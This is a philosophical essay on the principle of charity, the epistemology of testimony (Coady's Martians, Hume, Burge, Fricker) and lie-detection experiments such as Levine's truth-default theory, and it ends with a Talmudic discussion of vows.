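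None of these discoveries gives the owner a reason to think Steve irrational. To suspect him of spite, deceit or bluffing, she has to credit him with a goal and a sensible way of pursuing it, so she can lose all trust in him and still understand him very well. She would have to give up the presumption of rationality only if no set of beliefs and desires made sense of what he did, as with a man who asks the police to find his wife while holding her hand.

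### Flowerree's case against charity

Flowerree's main objection to the moral defence is that it accounts only for harm to the person being interpreted. When God asks Adam whether he ate the forbidden fruit, Adam says the woman gave it to him. Anyone who accepts his excuse out of charity puts the blame on Eve. Or suppose a male professor showers a promising female graduate student with compliments and opportunities. It is charitable to think he cares about her career, but if he is grooming her, the mistake will harm her.

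When one person accuses another, an interpreter may be unable to think the best of both. In 2018 Christine Blasey Ford testified that the US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her in high school. Kavanaugh denied it. Some people said they believed that she believed it. This reading makes neither of them a liar, but it means that she was wrong about her central claim. Flowerree argues that calling people ignorant can do them serious harm, because others then stop relying on what they say.

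She also expects power to influence who receives charity. A churchgoer usually risks much more by accusing a pastor of abuse than by accusing an outsider, so calls for charity will tend to protect respected members of a group. Lockard's complaint in *The Charitability Gap* about philosophers fits this prediction, though it needs testing on more than examples.

Flowerree's second objection is that oppression distorts what seems plausible. She draws on Karen Jones's discussion of reports that surprise their hearers. Suppose a Black colleague tells a white man about being followed around shops by security guards every week. The man finds this hard to believe because it has never happened to him. But his own experience is a poor guide to his colleague's, so he has an undercutting defeater for his sense that the report is implausible.

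Stereotypes have a similar effect. Flowerree says people may judge a female teacher harshly for not being nurturing, when they would call a man in her place an absent-minded professor. An interpreter who never thinks of the right explanation can't choose it, however charitable she tries to be. Flowerree thinks this also weakens the epistemic defence, because it makes charitable interpretations less likely to be true.

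She proposes replacing the principle of charity with an "Aim of Justice", which is to interpret people in a way that tracks the morally relevant features of the situation, including harm to others. She offers this as an ideal to work towards, not a rule that interpreters can simply apply. To get better at it, people with more power should read first-hand accounts by people with less, and try to see the matter fully from those writers' point of view before returning to their own.

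### How far do the objections reach?

A defender of charity could accept the point about third parties and include their harm in b. Flowerree replies that a principle that considers everyone would no longer be a principle of charity. This is partly a dispute about a name, but the numbers give her some support. Once the threshold falls to 0.25, the interpreter is ready to think ill of people who are probably innocent, which is hardly a presumption of good will.

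It is better to keep a high threshold for blame and a low one for precautions. This works well for another of Flowerree's examples, a woman on a first date who finds the man creepy but can't say why. She can go home early without concluding anything about his character. The professor is a harder case. His department can ask a second supervisor to join the meetings, which does him little harm if he is innocent. But barring him from supervising students would punish him on a suspicion, while doing too little would leave the student at risk.

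Another reply is that people should apply charity more evenly to accusers and the accused. Flowerree thinks this would still draw attention to individuals and away from the wider situation. It also wouldn't tell us whom to believe when two people contradict each other. But presumptions are only starting points for an inquiry. Investigators can presume that the accuser is sincere and knows what happened to her, and that the accused is innocent, and then look for evidence that defeats one of these presumptions. If they find none and still have to decide, they again have no way to tell whom to believe.

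Jones's defeater is also limited. It removes one reason to doubt the colleague's report about the shops, but adds no evidence that the report is true. Often this is enough, because the man had no other reason to doubt his colleague. If security footage also contradicted the report, he would still have to take the footage into account. Flowerree also admits that people may be unable to tell whether oppression is distorting their judgement in a particular case. She recommends seeking out other perspectives, which seems sensible whether or not their judgement is distorted.

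Flowerree also considers the worry that aiming at justice would make us bad friends. Faulkner (2018), in *Giving the benefit of the doubt*, observes that we can believe our friends even when the balance of evidence suggests that what they say is false. It is less clear whether friendship requires this. Basu (2018), in *Can Beliefs Wrong?*, describes a test by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff, who ask whether we would have a duty to take a pill that made us think better of our friends than the evidence supports, and say that we wouldn't.

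Flowerree replies that justice may allow us to favour our friends, but that the stakes of an interpretation matter even among friends. If you suspect that someone you love has been drinking, it matters whether they are chatting about their evening or asking for the car keys. She also imagines a partner who promises to collect your child from school but has great trouble keeping track of time. You can phone at three o'clock to make sure they have left without doubting that the promise is sincere.

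## Coady's Martians: from interpretation to the reliability of testimony

Philosophers call what people tell us testimony, whether or not they say it in court. We never check most of it. You know your own date of birth, for example, only because somebody told you. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that even a chemist who does her own experiments trusts the labels on the bottles.

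Charity seems to give us a reason to rely on testimony. If we can't understand people without presuming that they are mostly right, then perhaps we already have reason to believe anyone we understand. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady developed this idea from Davidson's work in his 1992 book *Testimony*.

### Hume's account

Coady wanted to replace the view of David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that we trust witnesses because "we are accustomed to find a conformity" between what they say and the facts. If a neighbour tells you that the baker has closed early, your reason for believing him, on Hume's view, is that people like him have usually been right about such things. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces our reasons for trusting testimony to perception, memory and inference.

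Coady asked whose observations Hume had in mind. If you may use only your own, you have very few, since most people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. If you may also use other people's, you know about those only from what people told you, so you are using testimony to support testimony. Coady (1994), in *Testimony, Observation and "Autonomous Knowledge"*, credits an early version of this charge to George Campbell, who criticised Hume's essay on miracles in 1762. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* replies that Hume never meant each of us to confirm other people's reports by ourselves.

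Coady also had a more ambitious objection. If experience shows that reports usually fit the facts, it could have shown that they usually don't. Coady used a story about Martians to argue that no one could discover this.

### The Martians

Suppose visitors to Mars have compiled what looks like a good dictionary of the local language. They hear one Martian tell another something they translate as "There's a red boulder behind the hill". They look and find no boulder. They check hundreds of similar remarks, and none fits the facts.

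The visitors might conclude that Martians give nothing but false reports. Coady thought they would have no reason to believe that the Martians were giving reports at all. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains, we could begin to interpret Martians only by assuming that the words they use in response to something refer to it. If their remarks have no such connection with boulders and hills, the dictionary has nothing to support it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

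1. If a community has testimony, its members make reports whose meaning other people can learn.
2. People can learn what reports mean only by comparing them with the facts.
3. The comparison works only if the reports mostly fit the facts.
4. So wherever there is testimony, it is generally reliable.
5. So we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to.

The first step is reasonably safe from Ludwig's example of creatures who talk about magnetic fields. A human visitor might not understand them, but they can learn their language from one another, and Coady was writing only about public languages.

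The second step is true of the first words anyone learns, since the visitors have to hear Martians talk about boulders while there are boulders in view. But once they know the words for "boulder", "behind" and "hill", they can understand the remark about the red boulder without looking behind the hill. This weakens the argument, because testimony is most useful when the hearer can't see for himself. The remarks that teach us a language are therefore mostly different from the ones we later rely on, and most of those later remarks could be false even if all the ones we learned from were true.

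Coady conceded part of this. According to a *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, he concluded that people who communicate must agree about what is evident and observable, but not about theoretical or hidden matters. The reviewer imagines a community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists have no trouble understanding the lies. If they later discover the community's real beliefs, they will understand those too, and those beliefs may be just as false.

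### Honest people who are mostly wrong

The philosopher Peter Graham challenged the third step in 2000. He imagined people who are honest and good at interpreting one another, but whose poor perception or memory leaves them with mostly false beliefs about anything outside their immediate surroundings.

Suppose one of them tells a neighbour that the well is beyond the mill. She remembers it there, but it is beyond the chapel. The neighbour understands her because everyone in the village uses "well" and "mill" correctly when standing in front of one. He also knows how bad people's memories are, so he assumes she is wrong and goes to look for himself.

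Davidson could point out that the villagers still have countless true beliefs, such as that wells contain water and that mills are bigger than buckets. These are the beliefs that charity protects best, but people hardly ever report them because everybody already knows them. So most of a person's beliefs can be true while most of her reports are false.

### From true beliefs to true assertions

The villagers at least say what they think. Now imagine people who are right about 95% of the things they speak about, but who are sincere in only 60% of their assertions. The rest of the time they assert the opposite of what they believe. If honesty has nothing to do with whether the speaker is right, 1,000 of their assertions will divide like this:

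| | Speaker's belief is true | Speaker's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is sincere | 570 true assertions | 30 false assertions |
| Speaker is insincere | 380 false assertions | 20 true assertions |

The 20 in the last box come from liars who are themselves mistaken and so tell the truth by accident. In total 590 assertions are true, or 59%:

(0.95 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.59.

An interpreter who presumes that these people have mostly true beliefs is right, yet 41% of what they tell her is false. If they never made a mistake, the share of true assertions would rise only from 59% to 60%. Nearly all the falsehoods come from dishonesty, which charity about beliefs does not reduce.

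Davidson's interpreter doesn't face this problem, because she records only what Kurt holds true and leaves out "Es regnet" when he says it just to keep his bicycle. Kurt's sister can't leave it out so easily, since she has to work out whether he means it. Coady's conclusion is about what people say, so he needs some argument that they usually say what they hold true. Lipton similarly complains that Coady "doesn't worry enough about the testifier's honesty".

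### How much lying can a language survive?

If s is the share of assertions that are sincere, the share that are true in this model is 0.05 + 0.9s. When s is one half, half of all assertions are true. Asking yes-or-no questions would then not help the visitors learn which Martian word meant "yes", because both answers would be equally common whatever the facts were.

If the Martians lied even more, the pattern would return in reverse. If they always asserted the opposite of what they believed, 95% of their answers would be false according to the dictionary, and the visitors should swap "yes" and "no", as Quine's linguist does when her translation goes badly. Coady was right to suspect the dictionary in cases like this, where the Martians' answers nearly always come out false.

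Patient visitors can learn the language even when only 60% of assertions are sincere. If the answers had no connection with the facts, at least 59 out of 100 would still fit by luck about 4% of the time, but 590 out of 1,000 practically never would. The "mostly" in the third step may therefore mean only a little more than half, which most of us wouldn't call reliable.

Lies can also be concentrated in some settings, which gives a counterexample to the fourth step. Suppose parents always tell the truth when they teach children words, but adults lie nine times in ten at the market, where they do most of their talking. The children will learn the language, and most of what they later hear in it will be false.

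People would probably stop listening before the language became impossible to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that we act on what people tell us. If most of it were untrue, our actions would mostly fail, and we would become less willing to take anyone's word. At the market, buyers would start checking the coins and weighing the flour themselves. So we have good reason to expect a fair amount of honesty wherever people still rely on one another's word. But this argument depends on how people react to being misled, which we know from experience, so it supports Hume's approach more than Coady's. Psychologists have since tried to measure how honest people are.

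### Shogenji: understanding people as evidence that they are reliable

Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, agrees that we can interpret people only if their testimony is generally credible, but he uses this to defend Hume. He argues that an interpreter has to assume that speakers are credible, but she can treat this as a hypothesis to try out rather than a presumption. If she then manages to interpret them, her success is evidence that the hypothesis is true.

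In his example, an interpreter suspects that "amer" means bitter. She tests this together with the hypothesis that testimony is credible. If both are true, the speaker should say "amer" when tasting something the interpreter finds bitter.

To put numbers on this, suppose she starts with a 10% chance that "amer" means bitter and, independently, a 50% chance that speakers are credible. The chance that both are true is then 5%. If both are true, a speaker who tastes something bitter says "amer" nine times in ten, and otherwise he says it one time in ten. Her confidence grows quickly:

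| Times in a row that a speaker says "amer" on tasting something bitter | Chance that "amer" means bitter and speakers are credible | Chance that speakers are credible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 32% | 64% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 99% |

She never had to presume that anyone was credible, and she could have found that they were not. Shogenji thinks the same is true of a young child, whose parents deliberately name things that she can see. By the time she understands people, she has the evidence she needs to trust them, even if she never thinks about it.

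This answers Coady's claim that interpretation requires a presumption of truth. But all the interpreter's evidence comes from tastes that she could check. A speaker might be truthful only about what his listener can taste. This hypothesis predicts the same observations as general truthfulness, so no number of tastings will count against it. The interpreter still doesn't know whether to believe a fruit seller who says the melons in his locked van aren't bitter.

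Shogenji has a second, broader argument. Suppose you read that it is snowing in Maine, and other people have told you that southbound trains usually come from there. You then see a southbound train with snow on its roof. If testimony were worthless, you would have no particular reason to expect this. Seeing the snow therefore supports the credibility of testimony, even though you never went to Maine or presumed that either report was true.

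Most adults have had thousands of small successes like finding a shop where somebody said it would be. This is a good answer to Coady's complaint that we each have too little evidence of our own. The evidence is strongest for reports whose consequences we would notice, and much weaker for what a stranger on a train says about his childhood.

### Burge: from making sense to telling the truth

The American philosopher Tyler Burge defended trust in testimony without appealing to interpreters or past experience. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, introduces Burge's view with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane and that it isn't as rainy there as in Seattle. You have no particular evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Burge argued in 1993 that you are entitled to believe her because what she says is intelligible and she presents it as true. Intelligibility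 is a sign that a statement comes from a rational being, and rationality is a sign of truth, since rational beings have mostly true beliefs and avoid making assertions about things they don't understand.

The obvious difficulty is that a rational person may have good reasons to lie. Burge accepted this, but held that reason has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may serve his own interests, but he goes against this function, so he isn't fully rational. In Burge's view, we may presume that people are fully rational, and therefore sincere, until we have special reason to doubt it.

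Graham agrees that we may usually take people at their word, but he doubts that this follows from the nature of reason. His first objection is that something can have a function and mostly fail at it. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give false alarms more often than not, but it still does its job if it saves enough rabbits. Likewise, even if reason has the function of telling others the truth, it might not do so reliably.

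Graham's second objection is that many reports depend on what the speaker has seen, and Burge himself later gave up the view that perception must be reliable in normal conditions.

Graham's third objection is the most persuasive. The function of my reason may be to give me true beliefs, but not to pass them on to you. Belief should follow the evidence, but an assertion is an action, and people choose actions for practical reasons. If Kurt persuaded himself that it was raining because he wanted to keep his bicycle at home, his reasoning would be faulty. If he knows that it is dry and tells his sister that it is raining, he may be behaving badly, but his reasoning need not be faulty. His remark is also intelligible, but his sister shouldn't believe it.

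### Fricker: grounds for trusting this speaker

Even if most reports were true, Coady would still need the fifth step, from reports in general to what a hearer may believe. Graham argued in 2000 that we should ask whether *accepting* reports is reliable, not just whether making them is. Dewhu uses this point against Coady in *Take My Word for It* (2010).

How many of our beliefs from testimony are true depends on which reports we accept. If a hearer of the 1,000 assertions in the earlier model rejects 90% of the false ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the true ones, she accepts 531 true assertions and 41 false ones. About 93% of the assertions she accepts are true, compared with 59% of those she hears. A hearer who especially likes flattery might do worse than 59%.

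Elizabeth Fricker has long argued that hearers should be selective. In 1994 she called the right to presume that speakers are trustworthy "a charter for the gullible", because too many speakers are insincere or incompetent. She wanted hearers to have grounds for trusting the particular speaker and to watch for signs that something is wrong. In *Unreliable Testimony*, she argues that if knowledge has to come from a reliable method, hearers need a filter that would catch any false testimony they might easily meet. The filter may work without their noticing it. How good it has to be depends on where they are, so even a very trusting tourist would be safe among people who never mislead visitors.

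Dewhu objects that we often lack this kind of evidence about a speaker, and that Fricker ends up relying on a general default of accepting what people say. Shogenji also finds Fricker's view hard to distinguish from a presumption of trust, since she allows such a presumption for some subjects. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argue that defenders of a presumption can also require hearers to stay alert. The two camps agree about a stranger who blushes and contradicts himself, but they disagree about what to do when there are no signs either way.

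In a similar example from Jennifer Lackey, an alien drops what looks like a diary in English about events on its home planet. Lackey thinks the finder shouldn't believe it, because he has no reason to think the writer was being serious, or even that the language is English. Defenders of a presumption in favor of testimony may say that he can believe it until something counts against it. Lackey's answer seems better, because even if every sentence makes sense when read as English, he still won't know whether he is holding a diary or a novel.

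### One stranger's word

Suppose you are lost and a stranger tells you to turn right for the petrol station. Coady's argument gives you some reason to think that you have understood the stranger and that the two of you would agree about the street in front of you. It doesn't show that he knows where the petrol station is or that he is being honest.

You normally know more than that. Smith, in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that we can't help combining what a person says with our other beliefs and experiences. You know that local people can usually find the nearest petrol station, that they seldom gain anything by misdirecting drivers, and that directions from strangers have generally worked for you before. Hume had this kind of evidence in mind, and it gives you a much better reason to turn right than understanding the sentence does.

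Dewhu suggests that speakers of a language should assume that others are sincere unless they have a reason for doubt. This may explain why it would be rude to ask the stranger for proof. But Dewhu accepts that such a rule gives a hearer no evidence that a particular speaker is telling the truth, and you can thank the stranger politely and still look at a map.

How much evidence you need also depends on what you could lose. If the petrol station must be either left or right, you have no other clue, and a wrong turn would waste five minutes, you should follow the stranger's directions even in a town where only 59% of assertions are true. If he then offers to sell you a gold watch for £500, you will understand him just as well, but you should have a jeweller check the watch before you pay.

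## Lie-detection experiments: do people presume honesty?

A driver who follows a stranger's directions presumes that the stranger is honest. Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments to measure how readily people presume honesty and how well they detect lies.

In a typical experiment, researchers film some people lying and others telling the truth, then ask a second group to judge who is lying. Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, used clips of students describing films. Some students said what they thought, while others praised a film they disliked or criticized one they liked. In one of the studies, each participant watched 24 clips and judged whether each was true or a lie.

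*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of lie-detection experiments, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages. In the typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages of about 52 seconds each, and half the messages were lies. The judges didn't know the speakers and had no training or lie detector.

People judging whether messages were truths or lies were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They called about 56% of messages true, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. Accuracy varied little, and fewer than one group of judges in seven scored above 60%. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths, so the groups seem to have differed mainly in how suspicious they were.

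This counts against Elizabeth Fricker's advice that hearers should watch for signs of something wrong, if the signs are in a stranger's face and voice. Bond and DePaulo's judges rejected 47% of lies and 39% of truths. At those rates, the selective hearer in the earlier example would have raised the share of truths among accepted statements from 59% to only about 62%, instead of 93%.

### Truth-default theory

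The American communication researcher Timothy Levine ran his first lie-detection experiment as a graduate student, with Steven McCornack. They made some participants suspicious and found that even these people believed more often than they doubted. Levine at first attributed this to lazy thinking, but later saw it as a sensible habit that usually leads people to the right answer.

Levine eventually concluded, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. Triggers include an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, and a warning from someone else. A strong enough trigger makes the hearer look for evidence, but she may still decide that the speaker is honest.

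Levine gives two reasons for thinking this default is good. Communication couldn't function without it, which is close to Coady's argument about the Martians, and most people are honest most of the time. As evidence for the second reason, Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* cites surveys in which most people report few lies and a few prolific liars account for most of the total. The average number of lies per day is therefore a poor guide to how often the person we are talking to lies. The surveys also rely on people to be honest about how often they lie, so they may well understate the amount of lying.

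Levine thinks judges do slightly better than chance because a few people lie so badly that they give themselves away. With everyone else, how honest a person seems has little to do with whether they are telling the truth, and most judges wrongly doubt awkward people who are truthful and believe smooth liars. In everyday life, people usually discover a lie later, when the liar confesses or other evidence turns up.

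### When most messages are honest

Most experimenters make half the messages lies, but few of us live among people who lie half the time. Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a simple model in 2001 to show how much this matters. If h is the share of messages that are honest, and judges recognise truths and lies at the rates Bond and DePaulo found, then

accuracy = (0.61 × h) + (0.47 × (1 − h)).

When 90% of messages are honest, the judges' expected accuracy is 0.549 + 0.047, or 59.6%. The table compares these judges with someone who believes everything she hears.

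| Share of messages that are honest | Accuracy of typical judges | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 90% |
| 10% | 48.4% | 10% |

When more than about 55% of messages are honest, a person who believes them all makes fewer mistakes than the judges who try to spot lies.

The formula always holds, because overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted in this way. It yields a testable prediction only if we assume that the two rates stay the same as h changes. If people who heard mostly lies became more suspicious, they would catch more of them, and accuracy would no longer rise in a straight line with h.

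In a formal test published in 2006, Levine, Rachel Kim, Park and Mikayla Hughes reported that accuracy is "a predictable linear function" of the share of honest messages. Levine, Clare and colleagues later varied that share in three live-interaction experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages in all three, with an average correlation of 0.61. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

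### Believing without asking

None of these experiments measures the default directly, because asking participants whether a message is a lie already brings lying to mind. Bond and DePaulo similarly argue that people come to regard a statement as truthful only after considering that it might not be. Truth bias is a tendency in how people answer when asked whether a message is a lie, but in Levine's theory, people in the default state don't ask themselves that question. Levine considered naming the theory after truth bias, but chose "default" partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

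To study whether people presume honesty by default, researchers have to find out what people think when nobody mentions honesty. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) reports that people seldom assess honesty without a prompt. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) says that without prompting, people's success at spotting lies as they hear them falls close to zero. Levine's favourite example is that psychology researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

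If that is typical, people notice far fewer lies in conversation than the 47% in Bond and DePaulo's results. They may still do well overall, because someone who never thinks about lying is like the person in the table who believes everything, and among mostly honest people she will usually be right.

However, some of the evidence that people presume honesty by default is only that participants didn't mention any suspicion. A participant who says nothing about the assistant may never have questioned his honesty, or may have questioned it briefly and decided that he seemed ordinary enough. The participant believes him in either case, but only the first case fits Levine's description.

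### Street's alternative: an informed guess

The psychologist Chris Street thinks that people have no fixed tendency to believe. In *ALIED*, short for "Adaptive Lie Detector", Street (2015) distinguishes information about a particular statement from information about statements of that kind. Suppose a salesman tells you that a used car has had one owner. The registration papers are information about this statement, and your experience of car salesmen is information about the kind. Street says that people rely on information about the statement when it is good and otherwise fall back on information about the kind. The people in lie-detection clips show few signs of whether they are lying, so viewers guess. They usually guess "true" because most people they meet tell the truth.

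People who expect lies should therefore guess "lie". Street cites research in which police officers did so, and Schindler and Reinhard mention similar findings for prisoners. Schindler and Reinhard also suggest that people's guesses depend on which mistake they think is worse. A police officer may think it worse to believe a liar, while someone talking to a friend may think it worse to make a false accusation. The example of Steve's fireworks involved the same kind of comparison. If Schindler and Reinhard are right, a person who answers "true" may just be reluctant to call anyone a liar.

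The setting can also make people too sceptical. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes an analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information online more often than they accepted false information.

Street's account also predicts that truth bias should shrink when people don't have to guess. He reports that it shrank in an experiment where participants could answer "unsure". Street and Kingstone (2016) gave people this option while they did a second task, and found no bias towards believing. This is good evidence that some of the truth bias in ordinary experiments comes from forcing people to choose.

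The two theories' predictions differ most clearly for a place where most people lie and everyone knows it. A fixed default would make people less accurate as lies became more common. Street predicts that they would become more accurate, because they would guess "lie" more often. Bond and DePaulo's judges recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they would be right 48.4% of the time if 90% of statements were lies. If those two recognition rates were swapped, they would be right 59.6% of the time. The three experiments by Levine and colleagues are evidence against Street only if the participants had come to expect lies, since people who don't know that most speakers are lying have no reason to change their guesses.

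Levine also writes that suspicion takes effort, whereas Street cites experiments in which people judged statements to be lies as quickly as they judged them to be true. Street holds that judging against one's expectations takes effort, so believing a statement takes effort when one expects a lie.

Street objects, fairly, that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so whenever someone suspects a lie, we can say that something must have triggered the suspicion. To test the theory, researchers have to name the trigger before they know what people will conclude.

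Even so, Street's experiments don't show that the default presumption of honesty is a guess. Street asks participants to judge whether a speaker is lying, but people who hear that the baker has closed early normally act on it without making that judgment. Street may be right about how people answer when someone raises the question of honesty, and Levine about what they do when nobody has.

### Giving people a reason to suspect a lie

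A motive to lie is a trigger that researchers can specify in advance. For *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) had 300 people, nearly all students, read a statement in which a Ms K. accuses a colleague of attempted sexual assault. One group first learned that the colleague had won a promotion over her and that the two had quarrelled. Another learned that she had been promoted and got on well with him. A third group learned nothing about her motives.

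The statement came in three versions of 992, 528 and 297 words. The longest had many features that research has found to be more common in true accounts, such as feelings, odd details and admitted gaps in memory. The researchers removed some of these from the shorter versions. The table shows how many readers in each group thought the statement was true.

| What readers learned first | Rich version | Medium version | Sparse version |
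|---|---|---|---|
| She had a motive to lie | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| She had no apparent motive | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Nothing about motives | 82% | 88% | 84% |

Each figure comes from only 31 to 35 people, so small differences mean little. But the fall from over 80% to just above half is large, and it happened only when readers knew of a motive and the statement was not the richest version.

The motive worked as an undercutting defeater should, giving readers a reason not to rely on Ms K.'s word alone. They turned to the statement itself and, despite the motive, believed it when it was good enough.

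Readers who knew nothing about motives believed all three versions about equally often, although they had rated the sparse one lower for quality. This fits Levine's theory, since they had the evidence in front of them but nothing had prompted them to use it. Street can explain why the motive mattered less when the statement was rich, but he has more difficulty explaining why readers who knew nothing about motives didn't use the differences in quality they had noticed.

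Ms K. is fictional, so the experiment can't show whether suspicion made anyone more accurate. Street describes a 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and others in which participants knew what incentive each speaker had to lie or tell the truth. The incentive determined whether the statement was a lie, and participants who relied on it were almost always right. Their accuracy fell to just under 80% when they could also observe the speaker's behaviour. Outside the laboratory, a motive is weaker evidence, because Ms K. could resent her colleague's promotion and still be telling the truth about what he did.

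### Does distrust help?

Even if people are too trusting, making them distrustful may not help them catch liars. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, expected it to make them worse at it, because distrustful people would rely more on mistaken ideas about how liars behave. In the first of their two studies, 93 students watched eight interviews with people who all denied taking $100 from an envelope, though some had taken it. Half the students had to squint while watching, to make them less trusting, and the others had to keep their eyes wide open. In a small pilot, squinting had lowered people's trust in photographed strangers.

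The squinting students rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars. The wide-eyed students got it the right way round.

Levine agreed that distrust makes people doubt honest speakers, but he didn't believe it could make them do so much worse than chance. Most of the signs people wrongly associate with lying, such as looking away, are equally common in liars and truth-tellers, so judges who rely on them should perform at chance. To do much worse, they would need to see unusual speakers, and he pointed out that the study had few speakers.

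Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, replied that distrust differs from suspicion. Suspicious people are unsure about someone's motives, while distrustful people expect the worst, so earlier research on suspicion doesn't settle the question. They added that one of the mistaken signs, hand movements, does point the wrong way. Over a quarter of participants mentioned it, but liars tend to move their hands less.

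Levine's objection about the speakers is strong, since two or three nervous truth-tellers could greatly affect the results from eight interviews. But it can't be the whole explanation, because both groups watched the same interviews and only the squinting group got them backwards. Repeating the experiment with many more speakers would show whether the reversal recurs. Until then, it is safer to conclude only that distrust leads people to reject some honest reports, which both sides accept.

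### Are trusting people more likely to believe?

If people presume honesty because they think well of others, those who think best of others should believe the most. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues tested this in three studies with 679 people (*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, 2025). They first measured how willing participants were to trust others and how trustworthy participants thought people were. Later, participants judged statements whose truth they were unlikely to know.

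In the first study, participants judged whether claims such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature" were true. In the second, the same claims appeared in speech bubbles beside icons of supposed earlier participants, and people judged whether each person was lying. The third study used statements by witnesses to thefts and traffic offences. Neither measure of trust reliably predicted how many statements people accepted in any of the studies.

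The trusting participants did expect fewer people to lie to them, but in the first two studies even that expectation didn't predict their answers. This is a problem for Street's account, which predicts that people who can't tell whether a claim is true will fall back on their view of how often others lie. Participants may instead have relied on a vague sense of what was plausible about alcohol and body temperature.

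The result is less of a problem for Levine, whose proposed default doesn't depend on a high opinion of people. Bertram and colleagues also mention earlier research in which more trusting people did show more truth bias, so the link may appear in some tasks and not in others. Answering a questionnaire about trivia is very different from deciding whether to lend a neighbour money.

### Is the presumption justified?

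People might presume honesty and be wrong to do so. The experiments alone can't show whether the presumption is a good one, because the experimenters decide how many of the messages are lies. The answer depends on how often people lie in the setting we care about, and on how harmful it is to believe a lie or disbelieve a truth.

The experiments show that judging honesty by a speaker's manner is a poor alternative to presuming it. Suppose you hear 1,000 messages from strangers, 900 of them honest, and judge them by manner as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants did. You will catch 47 of the 100 lies but disbelieve 351 honest messages. Only about 12% of the messages you disbelieve will be lies. Compared with believing everyone, this is worth doing only if being fooled is at least seven and a half times as bad as disbelieving someone honest. Being fooled might be that bad for a bank clerk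 approving large transfers, but the clerk can check documents instead of relying on the customer's manner.

This supports presuming that people are honest where most of them are, and dropping that presumption because of facts rather than fidgeting. Levine similarly recommends suspicion where lies are common or do serious harm. His evidence doesn't support presuming honesty at the market where adults lie nine times in ten, even if shoppers there still do so out of habit.

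The presumption also covers only whether speakers mean what they say. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a false statement isn't a lie if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. A student in Schindler and Reinhard's clips who sincerely praised a terrible film counted as telling the truth. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, discusses students who use references that an AI system has made up. A student who hands one in without checking it may be honest even though the reference is false.

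The experiments also don't test whether speakers are rational or mostly right, as Davidson's charity requires them to be. The thief who denies taking the $100 knows where it is and has a good reason to lie. The judges understand his denial, and many believe it.

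## A vow and a shopping order: from understanding a request to carrying it out

Wrongly deciding that a stranger in a film clip is honest need not have any further consequences, but a servant who misunderstands an order comes home with the wrong meat. People give orders, make requests and take vows to get something done, so whoever has to do it must work out what the words mean and then decide whether to act on them.

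### The value of a leg

Some very old discussions of this problem concern gifts to the Temple in Jerusalem. A person could promise the Temple his own value in two ways. Steinsaltz's *Arakhin 19a-b* (2012) explains that one kind of vow used a fixed scale from Leviticus, based on age and sex, and the other used the price he would fetch in the slave market. English translations call the first amount his "valuation" and the second his "assessment".

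A market price could cover part of a person. Someone who vowed the assessment of his forearm paid the difference between his price with it and his price without it. If a court set these prices at 50 and 40 silver coins, he owed 10. The fixed scale covered only whole people, so it is unclear what a man owed if he vowed the valuation of his leg.

According to the Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around 200 CE, he owes nothing. *Mishnayos Eruchin Perek 5 Mishnah 2* translates the ruling as he "has not said anything". If he had vowed the valuation of his head or his liver, he would owe the valuation of his whole self, because nobody can live without those.

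The Talmud, which records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, adds a conflicting ruling. In AlHaTorah's edition, Rav Giddel reports in the name of his teacher Rav that the man must pay the market price of the leg. The Talmud reconciles the two rulings by assigning them to different authorities. The Rabbis, meaning the other sages, hold that the man has said nothing, while Rabbi Meir would make him pay.

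Their reasons appear in a similar dispute about a man who vows the value of a baby less than a month old, who is too young for the fixed scale. In Hadran's *Arakhin 5*, Rabbi Meir holds that nobody makes such a vow for nothing. The man knows that the scale doesn't cover the baby, so he must have meant the market price. The Rabbis think that people sometimes do make such vows for nothing, so they take his words as they stand and he owes nothing.

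Rabbi Meir's reading is charitable because it assumes that the man knew the law and meant his vow to have some effect. But the Talmud also considers a reading on which he made a reasonable mistake. He knew that heads and livers have valuations and supposed that legs do too, in which case he never meant to promise a market price. This mistake would be easy to make about a leg but not about a cooking pot, since everyone knows that pots aren't on the scale.

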